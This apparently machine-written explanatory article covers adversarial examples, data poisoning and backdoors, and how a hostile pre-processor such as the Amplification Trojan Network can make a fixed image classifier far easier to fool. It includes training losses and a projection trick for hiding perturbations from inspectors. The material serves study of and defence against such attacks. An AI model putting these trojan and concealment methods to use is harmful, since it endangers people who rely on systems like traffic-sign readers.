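# Pre-processing networks that make unmodified classifiers more vulnerable to adversarial examples

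## What are adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors?

An image classifier is a trained program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign". In most working systems, other software processes the picture first. In a car that reads traffic signs, a camera records the road, a filter smooths out the sensor noise, and another program crops the sign and shrinks it to a fixed size before the classifier labels the result. *FAdeML* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) studies such a system, with a noise filter in front of a network trained on German traffic signs. It considers attackers who interfere in front of the camera, between the camera and the filter, or between the filter and the classifier. In all three cases, the filter itself works as intended.

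A hostile pre-processing filter could do a good deal of harm even if the classifier is exactly as its maker trained and tested it. Researchers have built filters that barely change ordinary pictures but let an attacker fool the classifier with much smaller alterations than it would otherwise take. The attack builds on a decade of work on adversarial examples, and people easily confuse it with two better-known attacks, data poisoning and backdoors.

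F is the target classifier, the trained model under attack, and G is the pre-processor, any function or network that transforms an input before F receives it. The pipeline F∘G takes an input x and returns F(G(x)). Users query only the pipeline. In the traffic-sign example, G does the filtering, cropping and resizing.

F receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one. Each number is scaled here so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. The network turns the list into one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and F outputs the most probable class.

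The loss measures how wrong that answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives, for each number in the picture, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the gradient with respect to the picture to change the picture so that the loss rises.

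### Small changes, measured

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label. For every sample, on every network they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. More formally, let x be a picture with correct label y, and let δ be the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

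F(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

with every value of x + δ still between 0 and 1. The number ε is the perturbation budget. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the phenomenon in essentially the same terms.

A budget needs a way to measure δ. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such metric matches human perception perfectly, but they still use these norms, as does most of the field.

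In the L∞ norm, a budget of 0.004 lets an attacker move every pixel value up or down by about one level, the smallest change that an ordinary eight-bit image file can hold. These images have 256 grey levels, numbered 0 to 255, so neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than one level, since the file format discards them. Carlini and Wagner showed that a change of one level can be enough to cause errors. They made a well-known network, Inception v3, misclassify pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

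The same change has a different size in the L2 norm, where its size also depends on the number of pixels. If every value moves by 0.004, the L2 distance is about 0.22 for a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels and about 1.6 for one of 224 × 224. Anyone comparing budgets across experiments has to check the norm, the pixel scale and, for L2, the picture size.

Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation has very little effect. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, but a network still got half of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

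Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the difference to the direction of the perturbation. Suppose a unit multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation δ shifts the total by w·δ, where w is the vector of weights. If the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the small changes add up to a shift of εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights have size 0.01 and ε is 0.004, the shift is about 6. If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and a typical shift is about 0.016. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography", in which a faint signal that lines up with the weights outweighs everything else. Deep networks are not linear, so for them this remains a hypothesis about how they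 behave locally.

### How attackers find them

The same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss L:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

This takes little compute and is very effective against simple models. With a perturbation budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a shallow softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

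A single large step can go in the wrong direction where the loss surface curves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping every value to within ε of the original. This is the basic iterative method (BIM). Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, and "projected" refers to bringing the picture back inside the allowed region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start PGD from a random point in that region. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. If they are right, accuracy under PGD is a fair measure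 of how well a network resists such attacks. Their evidence came from two datasets of small pictures.

With FGSM, BIM and PGD, the attacker fixes the budget and checks whether the label changes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For a linear classifier with two classes, an exact formula gives this perturbation, because the boundary is flat. DeepFool treats a deep network as if it were linear around the current picture, takes the step that the formula gives, and repeats until the label changes. This greedy procedure may miss the true minimum, but its perturbations averaged about a fifth of the size of FGSM's, and about a tenth on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

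Carlini and Wagner choose the wrong label t in advance. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) states their problem as minimising the distance between x and x + δ, subject to the classifier labelling x + δ as t and every value staying between 0 and 1. The label condition is hard to optimise directly because labels change abruptly, whereas losses change smoothly. Szegedy and colleagues had already replaced it with a penalty, minimising a weighted sum of the distance and the loss for the label t. Carlini and Wagner compared different objective functions and found that the choice could matter a great deal. Their attacks succeeded on 100% of images against defensive distillation, a training technique that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. A defence may therefore stop known attacks only because those attacks are weak.

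Searching within a fixed budget measures robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. Searching for the smallest perturbation measures the average distance to the nearest mistake. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs classified correctly. Sabotage of the kind described above would lower robust accuracy at a given ε, or shorten the average distance, while leaving clean accuracy roughly unchanged.

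An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one. Kurakin and colleagues note that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. In one of their targeted attacks, Khalid and colleagues tried to make a classifier label a stop sign as a 60 km/h speed limit sign.

An attacker's access to the model matters as much as their goal. White-box attackers know the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. Black-box attackers can only submit inputs and see the outputs, but they can use another model's gradients to compute a perturbation, which often fools the target model too. This is called transfer, and Szegedy and colleagues found it even between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. Transfer is far from reliable, however. Among their digit classifiers,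 examples made for one model produced error rates from 2% to 87% on another.

In a pipeline, the attacker also has to decide whether to compute the perturbation for F or for F∘G. A perturbation computed for F alone must survive whatever G does to it. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial pictures, photographed them with a phone and fed the photographs to the classifier. A large fraction still fooled it, although the attack had not accounted for the camera. Khalid and colleagues found that averaging filters undid all three of the attacks they tested, but the perturbation worked again when they computed it with the filter included. A benign pre-processor can therefore protect a classifier by accident, but an attacker who knows about it can account for it.

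The attacks so far tailor δ to one picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single δ that would change the label of most pictures. Their algorithm goes through a set of images and, whenever the current δ fails to change an image's label, adds the smallest change that would do so, then brings δ back within the budget. With an L∞ budget of 10 grey levels out of 255, about 0.04, the resulting patterns changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of new images on six ImageNet networks. A pattern made for one of them, VGG-19, fooled each of the other five more than half the time. To attack a new picture, an attacker who already has such a pattern only needs to add it to the picture.

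### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to put adversarial examples into training. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, and the error rate of a digit classifier on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Such results can mislead. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to handle FGSM's narrow range of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. Their own version states the goal as a problem with two layers:

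min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part attacks each training picture by finding the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss on those worst cases. In practice, PGD finds an approximate worst case at every training step.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the network they trained this way had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% under their strongest attack, which had an L∞ budget of 8 grey levels (about 0.03). The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean pictures, so training for resistance lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. The researchers, who reported these figures in 2017, called the result "still far from satisfactory".

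If adversarial training makes the loss small for every perturbation within the budget, then no perturbation within the budget fools the classifier. This guarantee follows from the formula, but a network with 45.8% robust accuracy falls well short of it. The guarantee also doesn't cover perturbations larger than the budget. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 remained robust up to that size, but its accuracy dropped sharply for slightly larger perturbations. Finally, the guarantee applies at the classifier's own input. In a pipeline that input is G(x), so the distance between G(x + δ) and G(x) must be within the budget, however small δ is.

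### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model learned from it behaves as the attacker wants. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from messages marked as spam. An attacker sends junk mail full of words that are common in the victim's legitimate mail. The junk enters the training set as spam, and the retrained filter begins to classify legitimate messages as spam too. The attacker doesn't have to alter those messages. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, stress that poisoning requires no control over what the model receives once it is in use. Poisoning may also require little data. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, added three captioned pictures to a training set of three million, and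 the resulting models gave a chosen picture the chosen wrong label 40% of the time.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a system. The system works normally until an input contains the trigger, a pattern or property that activates the behaviour. For example, an office door with face recognition might admit staff and keep strangers out, but also open for anyone wearing glasses with a particular chequered frame. The frame is the trigger, and testing the door with ordinary faces would not reveal it. Attackers often plant backdoors through the training data. Carlini and Terzis pasted a small checkerboard patch onto training pictures and paired them with captions for the label they wanted. When they altered 0.01% of the training set, about 300 pictures, the patch produced that label on new pictures about half the time. The models' accuracy on ordinary pictures did not drop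 by a statistically significant amount.

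## How can a pre-processor weaken a classifier without changing it?

Natural images vary in only some of the ways that a picture can. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, for example, so a photograph rarely contains a strong checkerboard of single light and dark pixels. An amplifying pre-processor could pass pictures through unchanged, except that it measures how much checkerboard each one contains, multiplies that amount by 40, and adds the result back as a different pattern to which the classifier responds strongly. An ordinary photograph contains almost no checkerboard, so it reaches the classifier almost unchanged and gets the same label. But if an attacker adds a faint checkerboard, the pre-processor turns it into a pattern 40 times as strong.

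### A picture with two pixels

The smallest example has images of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, where mid-grey is zero and darker pixels have negative values. In this example, the second pixel of every natural image is exactly mid-grey, so natural images have the form (x₁, 0). The classifier F uses only the first pixel, and labels an image "light" if x₁ is positive and "dark" if it is negative. To change the label of (0.5, 0), an attacker has to lower x₁ by more than 0.5.

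Now place a pre-processor in front of F that adds k times the second pixel to the first:

G(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + k·x₂, x₂).

Natural images pass through unchanged because k times zero is zero, so clean accuracy is the same for any k. But with k = 40, an attacker who lowers the second pixel by 0.0125 lowers the first pixel that F receives by 0.5. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary changes both pixels slightly and has an L2 length of 0.5/√(1 + k²), also about 0.0125. The attacker now needs a perturbation one fortieth as large, even though F has not changed.

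### The general case

For pictures of any size, let u be a pattern that natural images hardly contain and a a pattern to which F is sensitive, both scaled to length 1. The product u·x measures how much of u the picture x contains. The pre-processor is

G(x) = x + k (u·x) a.

In the two-pixel example, u is the second pixel and a is the first. Suppose that F alone would mislabel a natural image x if an attacker added r units of a. With G in place, the attacker adds r/k units of u instead. G turns these into r units of a, so F receives x + r·a plus a small amount of u. Unless that small amount cancels the effect, the pipeline makes the same mistake. This argument doesn't require F to be linear.

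The attacker doesn't need to know u either, because gradient attacks find it. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pipeline's input is

∇ₓL(F(G(x)), y) = J_G(x)ᵀ g,

where g is the gradient with respect to F's own input, evaluated at G(x). J_G(x) is the Jacobian of G, a table of how fast each output value of G changes with each input value. For the pre-processor above, the product works out as

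g + k (a·g) u.

The added term points along u and grows in proportion to k, so it dominates when k is large. FGSM or PGD run against the whole pipeline will therefore push the picture along u. A perturbation computed for F alone follows g, contains little of u, and is amplified only slightly.

A general bound limits how much damage any pre-processor can do. The Lipschitz constant of a function, written Lip here, is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The margin M is the lead of the correct class's logit over the runner-up. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that no perturbation with an L2 norm below M/(√2·Lip(F)) can change the label that F gives. The √2 appears because a perturbation can lower one logit and raise another at the same time. When two functions run one after the other, the Lipschitz constant of the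 combination is at most the product of the two constants. Any perturbation that fools the pipeline must therefore satisfy

‖δ‖₂ ≥ M / (√2 · Lip(F) · Lip(G)),

with the margin taken at G(x). For the L∞ norm, with both Lipschitz constants measured in that norm, the factor is 2 instead of √2, as *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows. An honest filter that averages neighbouring pixels has a Lipschitz constant of about 1 and leaves the bound roughly where it was. A pre-processor that stretches some direction by 40 lowers it by a factor of 40.

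A lower bound doesn't show that a perturbation that small exists. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that large Lipschitz bounds don't prove that there are adversarial examples, although small ones rule them out. The bounds they computed for eight layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. Such products can be far too pessimistic. Estimates by Tsuzuku and colleagues imply that, for one ordinarily trained network, the perturbations an attack found were about 80 times larger than the guaranteed minimum.

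In the two-pixel example, by contrast, the bound is almost exact. F has a single score there, so the √2 drops out, and the bound is 0.5/40.02, or 0.0125. The bound is tight because G maps the direction it stretches most exactly onto the direction in which F is most sensitive. Two unrelated functions would rarely align this well, but an attacker can design G to match F.

### Why tests on natural images miss the gain

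If natural images fill only a flat subspace of all possible pictures, running G on them tests only how G treats differences within that subspace. In the two-pixel example, G gives the same output on every natural image whatever the value of k, so even millions of natural images would provide no evidence about k. To test k, the inputs would need to have a component along u.

Real images come fairly close to fitting this description. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in a collection of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) applied it to CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each. The top 98 directions held 90% of the variance and the top 216 held 95%, so the remaining 2,800 or more directions shared only 5%.

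Ordinary training can also leave large gains in such directions. Melamed and colleagues studied two-layer networks trained on data that lie exactly in a subspace. No training example produces a gradient for the part of the first-layer weights that points out of the subspace, so that part keeps its random starting values. They proved that small perturbations out of the subspace can then change the predicted label. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, made the networks more robust. Their theorems concern simple classifiers, but a trained pre-processor could pick up unwanted gain in the same way, and an attacker who writes G can choose that gain deliberately.

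### What limits the gain

Real images contain at least a little of almost every pattern, and a large gain amplifies these natural traces as well. In the two-pixel example, suppose the first pixel is always 0.5 or −0.5, while the second varies naturally, following a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.005, a little over one grey level. G then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005k to the pixel that F reads. If the noise is large enough, it changes the label without an attacker.

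| Gain k | Smallest successful perturbation of (0.5, 0) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.0125 | 99.4% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 84.1% |
| 400 | 0.00125 | 59.9% |

At k = 40, the attacker's perturbation is 2.5 times the standard deviation of natural images along u, and few natural images deviate that far from the mean. At k = 100, the perturbation equals the standard deviation, and about one image in six gets the wrong label. Preserving clean accuracy therefore requires a perturbation a few times larger than the natural variation, so the attacker's best choice for u is a direction in which natural images vary least.

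Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, worked out a related case, in which the images form a single bell-shaped cloud centred on the classifier's boundary. If the classifier initially ignores u, the share of images that change label is

(1/π) · arctan(k·s_u/s),

where s_u is the standard deviation along u and s is the standard deviation along the direction that the classifier reads. In their own example, s is 1,000 times s_u. Turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees, most of the way towards the faint direction, changed the label of only 0.2% of the images.

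A non-linear pre-processor can leave ordinary images almost unaffected by amplifying only the amount of u that exceeds the natural range. However, the attacker's perturbation still has to exceed that range.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin were originally trying to explain ordinary adversarial examples. They disagreed with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that many tiny changes add up because pictures have so many pixels. They argued that a classifier's normal score also adds up over all the pixels, so extra pixels should give the attacker no relative advantage. They tested this by enlarging handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. The perturbations needed to fool the two classifiers were equally visible.

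In their view, vulnerability depends on the angle of the classifier's boundary. A boundary can separate two classes of natural images correctly and still tilt so far that it passes close to all of them. A small change in a direction in which natural images don't vary then moves an image across the boundary. They found that linear classifiers tilt this way when overfitted to their training data, and that a stronger penalty on large weights reduces the tilt.

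Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, turned the explanation into an attack. Take a linear classifier that labels a picture by the sign of w·x, and a unit vector u with u·x = 0 for every natural image. The attacker replaces w with

w′ = w + k·u.

On natural images the score is w′·x = w·x + k(u·x) = w·x, so every label and every score stays the same. To find an adversarial example, reflect x through the new boundary:

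x̃ = x − 2 (w′·x) w′ / ‖w′‖².

The score of x̃ is −w′·x, so x̃ gets the opposite label with equal confidence. The distance between x and x̃ is 2|w·x|/‖w′‖. The numerator doesn't depend on k, while ‖w′‖ grows without limit as k does, so the distance shrinks towards zero.

For a linear classifier, an attacker can get the same result without changing w. With the pre-processor G(x) = x + k(u·x)a, the pipeline's score is w·x + k(u·x)(w·a). If the attacker scales a so that w·a = 1, the score equals w′·x for every picture. In the two-pixel example, F keeps its weights (1, 0), but the pipeline behaves like a classifier with weights (1, 40).

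Tanay and colleagues tried tilting on a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. For u they used the direction in which the training images varied least, which they expected to lie in the outer pixels, which the digits never reach. They raised k from 0 to 100 in five models. The error rate stayed at 2.0%, while the perturbation needed to change the classification of a 3 to a 7 became smaller and smaller.

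### Tilting the first layer of a network

The researchers then attacked a four-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. It classified house numbers from SVHN, a collection of street-view photographs. Its first layer multiplied each picture's 3,072 values by a table of weights to produce 512 features.

They ran PCA on the training pictures and on the features, and rewrote the table in terms of the resulting directions. Each entry then measures how strongly one picture direction affects one feature direction. They assigned the value k to the entry that links the faintest picture direction to the strongest feature direction. A perturbation of size ε along the faint direction then moves the features by kε along the direction in which they normally vary most. They linked the second-faintest picture direction to the second-strongest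 feature direction, and so on for d pairs. They also scaled each gain to the spread of its feature direction, so that an attacker would need a perturbation of about the same size to push the features along any of them.

With d = 32 and k = 40, test accuracy was 92.0% both before and after the change. Over 1,000 test images, the median L2 size of the perturbations fell from 1.5 to 0.067, a factor of about 22. The attack continued until the network gave the chosen wrong class a probability of 0.95, so these perturbations are larger than the minimum needed to change a label. The network stayed robust to imperceptible changes if d or k was too small, and accuracy on ordinary pictures began to fall if they were too large, as in the two-pixel example.

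An L2 perturbation size of 0.067 spread over 3,072 values comes to about 0.3 of a grey level per value. The attack kept values between 0 and 1 but did not round them to whole grey levels. Saving the perturbed picture as an eight-bit file would round many of the changes to zero, so an attacker who can only submit such files might need a somewhat larger perturbation.

This version of the attack rewrites the classifier's weights. It is also hard to apply to modern image networks, whose early layers are usually convolutional, so each unit takes input from only a small patch of the picture, often 3 × 3 pixels. Tanay and colleagues explain that such a patch has too few dimensions for tilting in many directions. Later layers have more dimensions, but small changes to the picture tend not to reach their faint directions. A pre-processor that handles the whole picture avoids both problems.

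### The steganogram decoder

To build such a pre-processor, Tanay and colleagues applied the same tilt to the identity map, the layer that returns its input unchanged. They called the result a steganogram decoder, after steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another.

They ran PCA on the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Write x*ᵢ for the amount of the i-th direction in the picture x, counting from the strongest direction (1) to the faintest (3,072). The decoder leaves every amount as it is except the d strongest, to which it adds amplified copies of the d faintest:

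x*ᵢ → x*ᵢ + kᵢ · x*₃₀₇₃₋ᵢ, for i = 1, …, d.

The gain k₁ equals the tilting factor k, which is set to 450. The other gains are lower, in proportion to the natural spread of the direction that receives the copy.

Someone who wants to hide a target picture t inside an ordinary picture x replaces the d faintest amounts in x with

x̃*₃₀₇₃₋ᵢ = (t*ᵢ − x*ᵢ) / kᵢ.

The decoder multiplies this by kᵢ and adds the product to x*ᵢ, which gives exactly t*ᵢ. For instance, if the target has 9 more units of the strongest direction than x, the encoder writes 9/450 = 0.02 into the faintest direction, and the decoder turns that back into 9. The altered picture looks like x before decoding because it differs from x only in faint directions, but once decoded, its d strongest amounts are those of t.

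The researchers tried values of d up to 1,024, and even at that value the decoder barely changed how an ordinary picture looked. At high enough values, the decoded picture was indistinguishable from the target. They described decoders as stand-alone modules that pass their vulnerability on to any system placed behind them, and called this possibility "contamination attacks". The attacker would not need to know anything about the classifier, because the decoder gives the classifier a picture of whatever the attacker chose.

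They illustrated the decoder with images but did not report the accuracy of a classifier behind it, so contamination remained a proposal. The attack would probably work, since a competent classifier should label a picture of a ship as a ship. But the decoded picture is a mixture. With d = 1,024, its strongest third comes from the target, its middle third comes from the original picture, and its faintest third holds the code. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives some reason to be cautious about judging such mixtures by eye. Networks given only the 16 strongest directions of CIFAR-10, which hold about 72% of the variance, learned the training pictures almost perfectly but did poorly on new ones, so classifiers evidently use fainter detail too.

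Clean accuracy is also unmeasured. The decoder slightly alters every ordinary picture, and adversarial examples show that even a barely visible change can alter the classifier's label.

### Adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training protects F only against perturbations within a set budget at F's input. An attacker who controls G can exceed that budget with a much smaller change to the original picture. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 grey levels. If G has a gain of 40 in the L∞ norm, it can turn a perturbation of one grey level into one of 40 levels at F's input, five times that budget.

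A robust F forces the attacker to use a larger gain k. If F alone withstands perturbations up to size r along the pattern a, the attacker needs a perturbation of about r/k. Natural variation limits k, but that limit rises with r, because a classifier that tolerates twice as much disturbance also tolerates twice as much amplified natural noise before its clean accuracy suffers. In the two-pixel example, moving the natural images from ±0.5 to ±1 doubles r. The attacker can then raise k from 40 to 80, with the same clean accuracy of 99.4% and the same perturbation of 0.0125. In this simple model, the smallest perturbation the attacker needs depends on the natural variation along u, not on the robustness of F.

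Formal guarantees have the same gap. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) contrasts adversarial training, which offers no proof, with certification methods, which use the Lipschitz constant to prove that no perturbation within a given radius changes the label. A certificate for F alone with radius r guarantees only a radius of r/Lip(G) for the pipeline, and the designer of a hostile G can make that as small as they like. Robustness doesn't help against the steganogram decoder, because F receives what looks like a picture of something else and labels it accordingly.

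The argument shows only that adversarial training of F does not rule out the attack. Hu, Zhu and colleagues later trained a pre-processor that defeated adversarially trained classifiers in practice (*Amplification Trojan Network*, 2023).

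## How is such a network trained, and how well did it work?

Tanay and colleagues built their steganogram decoder from a formula and did not measure how well a classifier performed behind it. Hu and colleagues instead trained an amplifying pre-processor, which they named the Amplification Trojan Network (ATNet), and tested it in front of several image classifiers. Their paper appeared in *Neurocomputing* in 2022 and as a preprint in 2023.

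### A denoiser in reverse

ATNet started from a defence by Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017). In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, they put a denoiser network in front of an image classifier to remove adversarial perturbations. They trained only the denoiser and kept the classifier's weights fixed. Two of them, Jun Zhu and Xiaolin Hu, later worked on ATNet.

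Liao and colleagues first trained the denoiser by penalising any difference in pixel values between its output and the clean picture. On ImageNet pictures with perturbations of up to 16 grey levels, this denoiser cut the average pixel error by about 60%, but the classifier's accuracy was 14.4% without the denoiser and 13.8% with it. To find out why, the researchers compared the classifier's internal features for clean and denoised pictures, layer by layer. The noise the denoiser missed grew from one layer to the next, and at the top layer it was nearly as large as the noise from an untreated adversarial picture.

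They then changed the loss to compare the classifier's logits for the denoised and clean pictures instead of comparing their pixels. Accuracy on the same perturbed pictures rose to 69.2%, even though the denoised pictures now contained more pixel noise than the adversarial ones. Clean accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser removed part of the perturbation and also added a pattern of its own that pushed the classifier towards the right label. Hu and colleagues kept this arrangement but trained the network to make the classifier more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

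The denoiser won first place among 107 teams in a 2017 competition on adversarial defences, but a later attack defeated it. Liao and colleagues had tested it on perturbations computed for classifiers without the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, instead ran PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. With a budget of 4 grey levels, accuracy fell to 0%, and every targeted attack succeeded. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still credits the denoiser with better robustness to white-box attacks.

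A stronger search can refute a defence by finding a perturbation that gets through. It cannot refute ATNet in the same way, because an attack needs only one perturbation that works and a stronger search can only find more of them for the classifier with ATNet in front. However, the search might also find more for the classifier alone, in which case less of the vulnerability would be due to ATNet.

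### The network and its switch

ATNet is a U-Net, a type of network whose output is the same size as its input. The first half shrinks the picture in stages, so that each unit summarises an increasingly large region. The second half enlarges the result back to full size, and at each stage it receives the detail that the first half had at that size. Liao and colleagues had chosen this design because a plain network that squeezes the picture through a narrow middle loses fine detail. Their plain version cut accuracy on clean pictures from 76.7% to 58.3%, while the U-Net reduced it only to 75.3%.

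Hu and colleagues also gave ATNet a switch. The classifier receives G(x) when ATNet is on and x when it is off. They recommend leaving ATNet off most of the time, because an inspector who ran one of the attacker's pictures with it on would see an ordinary-looking picture get a plainly wrong label. With ATNet off, the label would be correct. The experiments compare the two settings but do not include a mechanism for switching between them.

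The attack has to meet five conditions. Here y is the correct label and t is the wrong label that the attacker wants.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F(x) = y | The classifier labels the clean picture correctly. |
| F(G(x)) = y | Identity: it still does so with ATNet on. |
| F(x + δ) = y | Concealment: with ATNet off, the perturbed picture gets the correct label. |
| F(G(x + δ)) = t | Attack: with ATNet on, the perturbed picture gets the attacker's label. |
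| ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε | Imperceptibility: no pixel value changes by more than ε. |

An ordinary adversarial example fools F directly, so it violates the concealment condition, which requires that δ have no effect on F unless ATNet is on.

### Training

The first condition depends only on the classifier, which is already trained. The training of G aims at the second and fourth conditions, with one loss for each. If Z(x) stands for the logits that F computes for x, the identity loss is

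L_id = ‖Z(G(x)) − Z(x)‖₂².

It is small when F gives almost the same scores with ATNet as without it. The attack loss is the cross-entropy between the pipeline's output on the perturbed picture and the attacker's label:

L_att = CE(Z(G(x + δ)), t).

Training adjusts the weights of G to minimise c·L_id + L_att, where c sets how much clean behaviour counts relative to the attack. Hu and colleagues tried values of c from 0 to 1,000 and chose 100, 500 or 150, depending on the attack that supplied the perturbations.

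The attack loss depends on both G and δ, so the training alternates between them:

1. Take training pictures and choose a wrong label t for each.
2. Hold G fixed and search for a perturbation δ within the budget that makes the pipeline output t.
3. Hold the perturbed pictures fixed and update G to lower the combined loss.
4. Repeat with new pictures.

The best perturbations change as G changes, so the researchers computed new ones in each round. They trained G for 20 passes through the training data. F's weights never change, but the gradients have to pass through F to reach G, so training ATNet requires the weights of F or of a similar classifier.

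Hu and colleagues point out that the loop closely resembles adversarial training. But both steps in ATNet's training lower the attack loss, whereas the two steps in adversarial training work against each other. The search finds a perturbation that already works fairly well, and the update then makes G respond to it more strongly.

Tanay and colleagues had found convolutional layers hard to tilt, but training still made ATNet, which consists of such layers, an effective amplifier. Unlike the linear construction, ATNet has many layers and can respond differently to different pictures, so it does not need one faint direction for all of them.

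### Keeping the perturbation harmless when ATNet is off

Hu and colleagues modified FGSM and BIM to produce what they call concealable adversarial examples, which are meant to fool the pipeline but not F alone. Penalizing any change in F's logits with the term ‖Z(x + δ) − Z(x)‖₂² is a natural way to do this, but it has no effect on FGSM. FGSM computes a single gradient at δ = 0, where the penalty is at its minimum of zero and so has zero gradient.

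They therefore measure concealment with the cross-entropy between F's output on x + δ and the correct label, which generally does have a slope at δ = 0. Let g_con be its gradient and g_att the gradient of the attack loss, both with respect to δ. The method subtracts from g_att the part that lies along g_con:

g_⊥ = g_att − (g_con·g_att / ‖g_con‖²) g_con,

and then takes one full step:

δ = −ε · sign(g_⊥).

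A small step against g_⊥ lowers the attack loss but leaves F's own loss almost unchanged, because g_⊥ is perpendicular to g_con.

For example, in a two-pixel image with g_con = (3, 1) and g_att = (−1, −2), ordinary FGSM raises both pixels by ε. This lowers the attack loss by about 3ε but raises F's own loss by about 4ε. The modified method uses g_⊥ = (0.5, −1.5), so it lowers the first pixel and raises the second. This lowers the attack loss by only about ε and F's own loss by about 2ε. F's loss still changes because taking the sign turns the step away from the perpendicular direction, so the concealment is only approximate.

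The projection worked well. With ordinary FGSM against the pipeline, F's accuracy on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images was below 90% with ATNet off. With the projection, accuracy with ATNet off was close to the clean accuracy of 95%, and the attack with ATNet on was about as strong as before.

The simple penalty does affect the multi-step attack, because δ is no longer zero after the first step. When Hu and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, c_h, from 0 to 300, concealment improved a little for untargeted attacks and hardly at all for targeted ones, while both kinds of attack quickly became weaker. They therefore set c_h to zero in their other experiments. With that setting, the "concealable" ten-step attack is BIM run against the pipeline, with no term for concealment.

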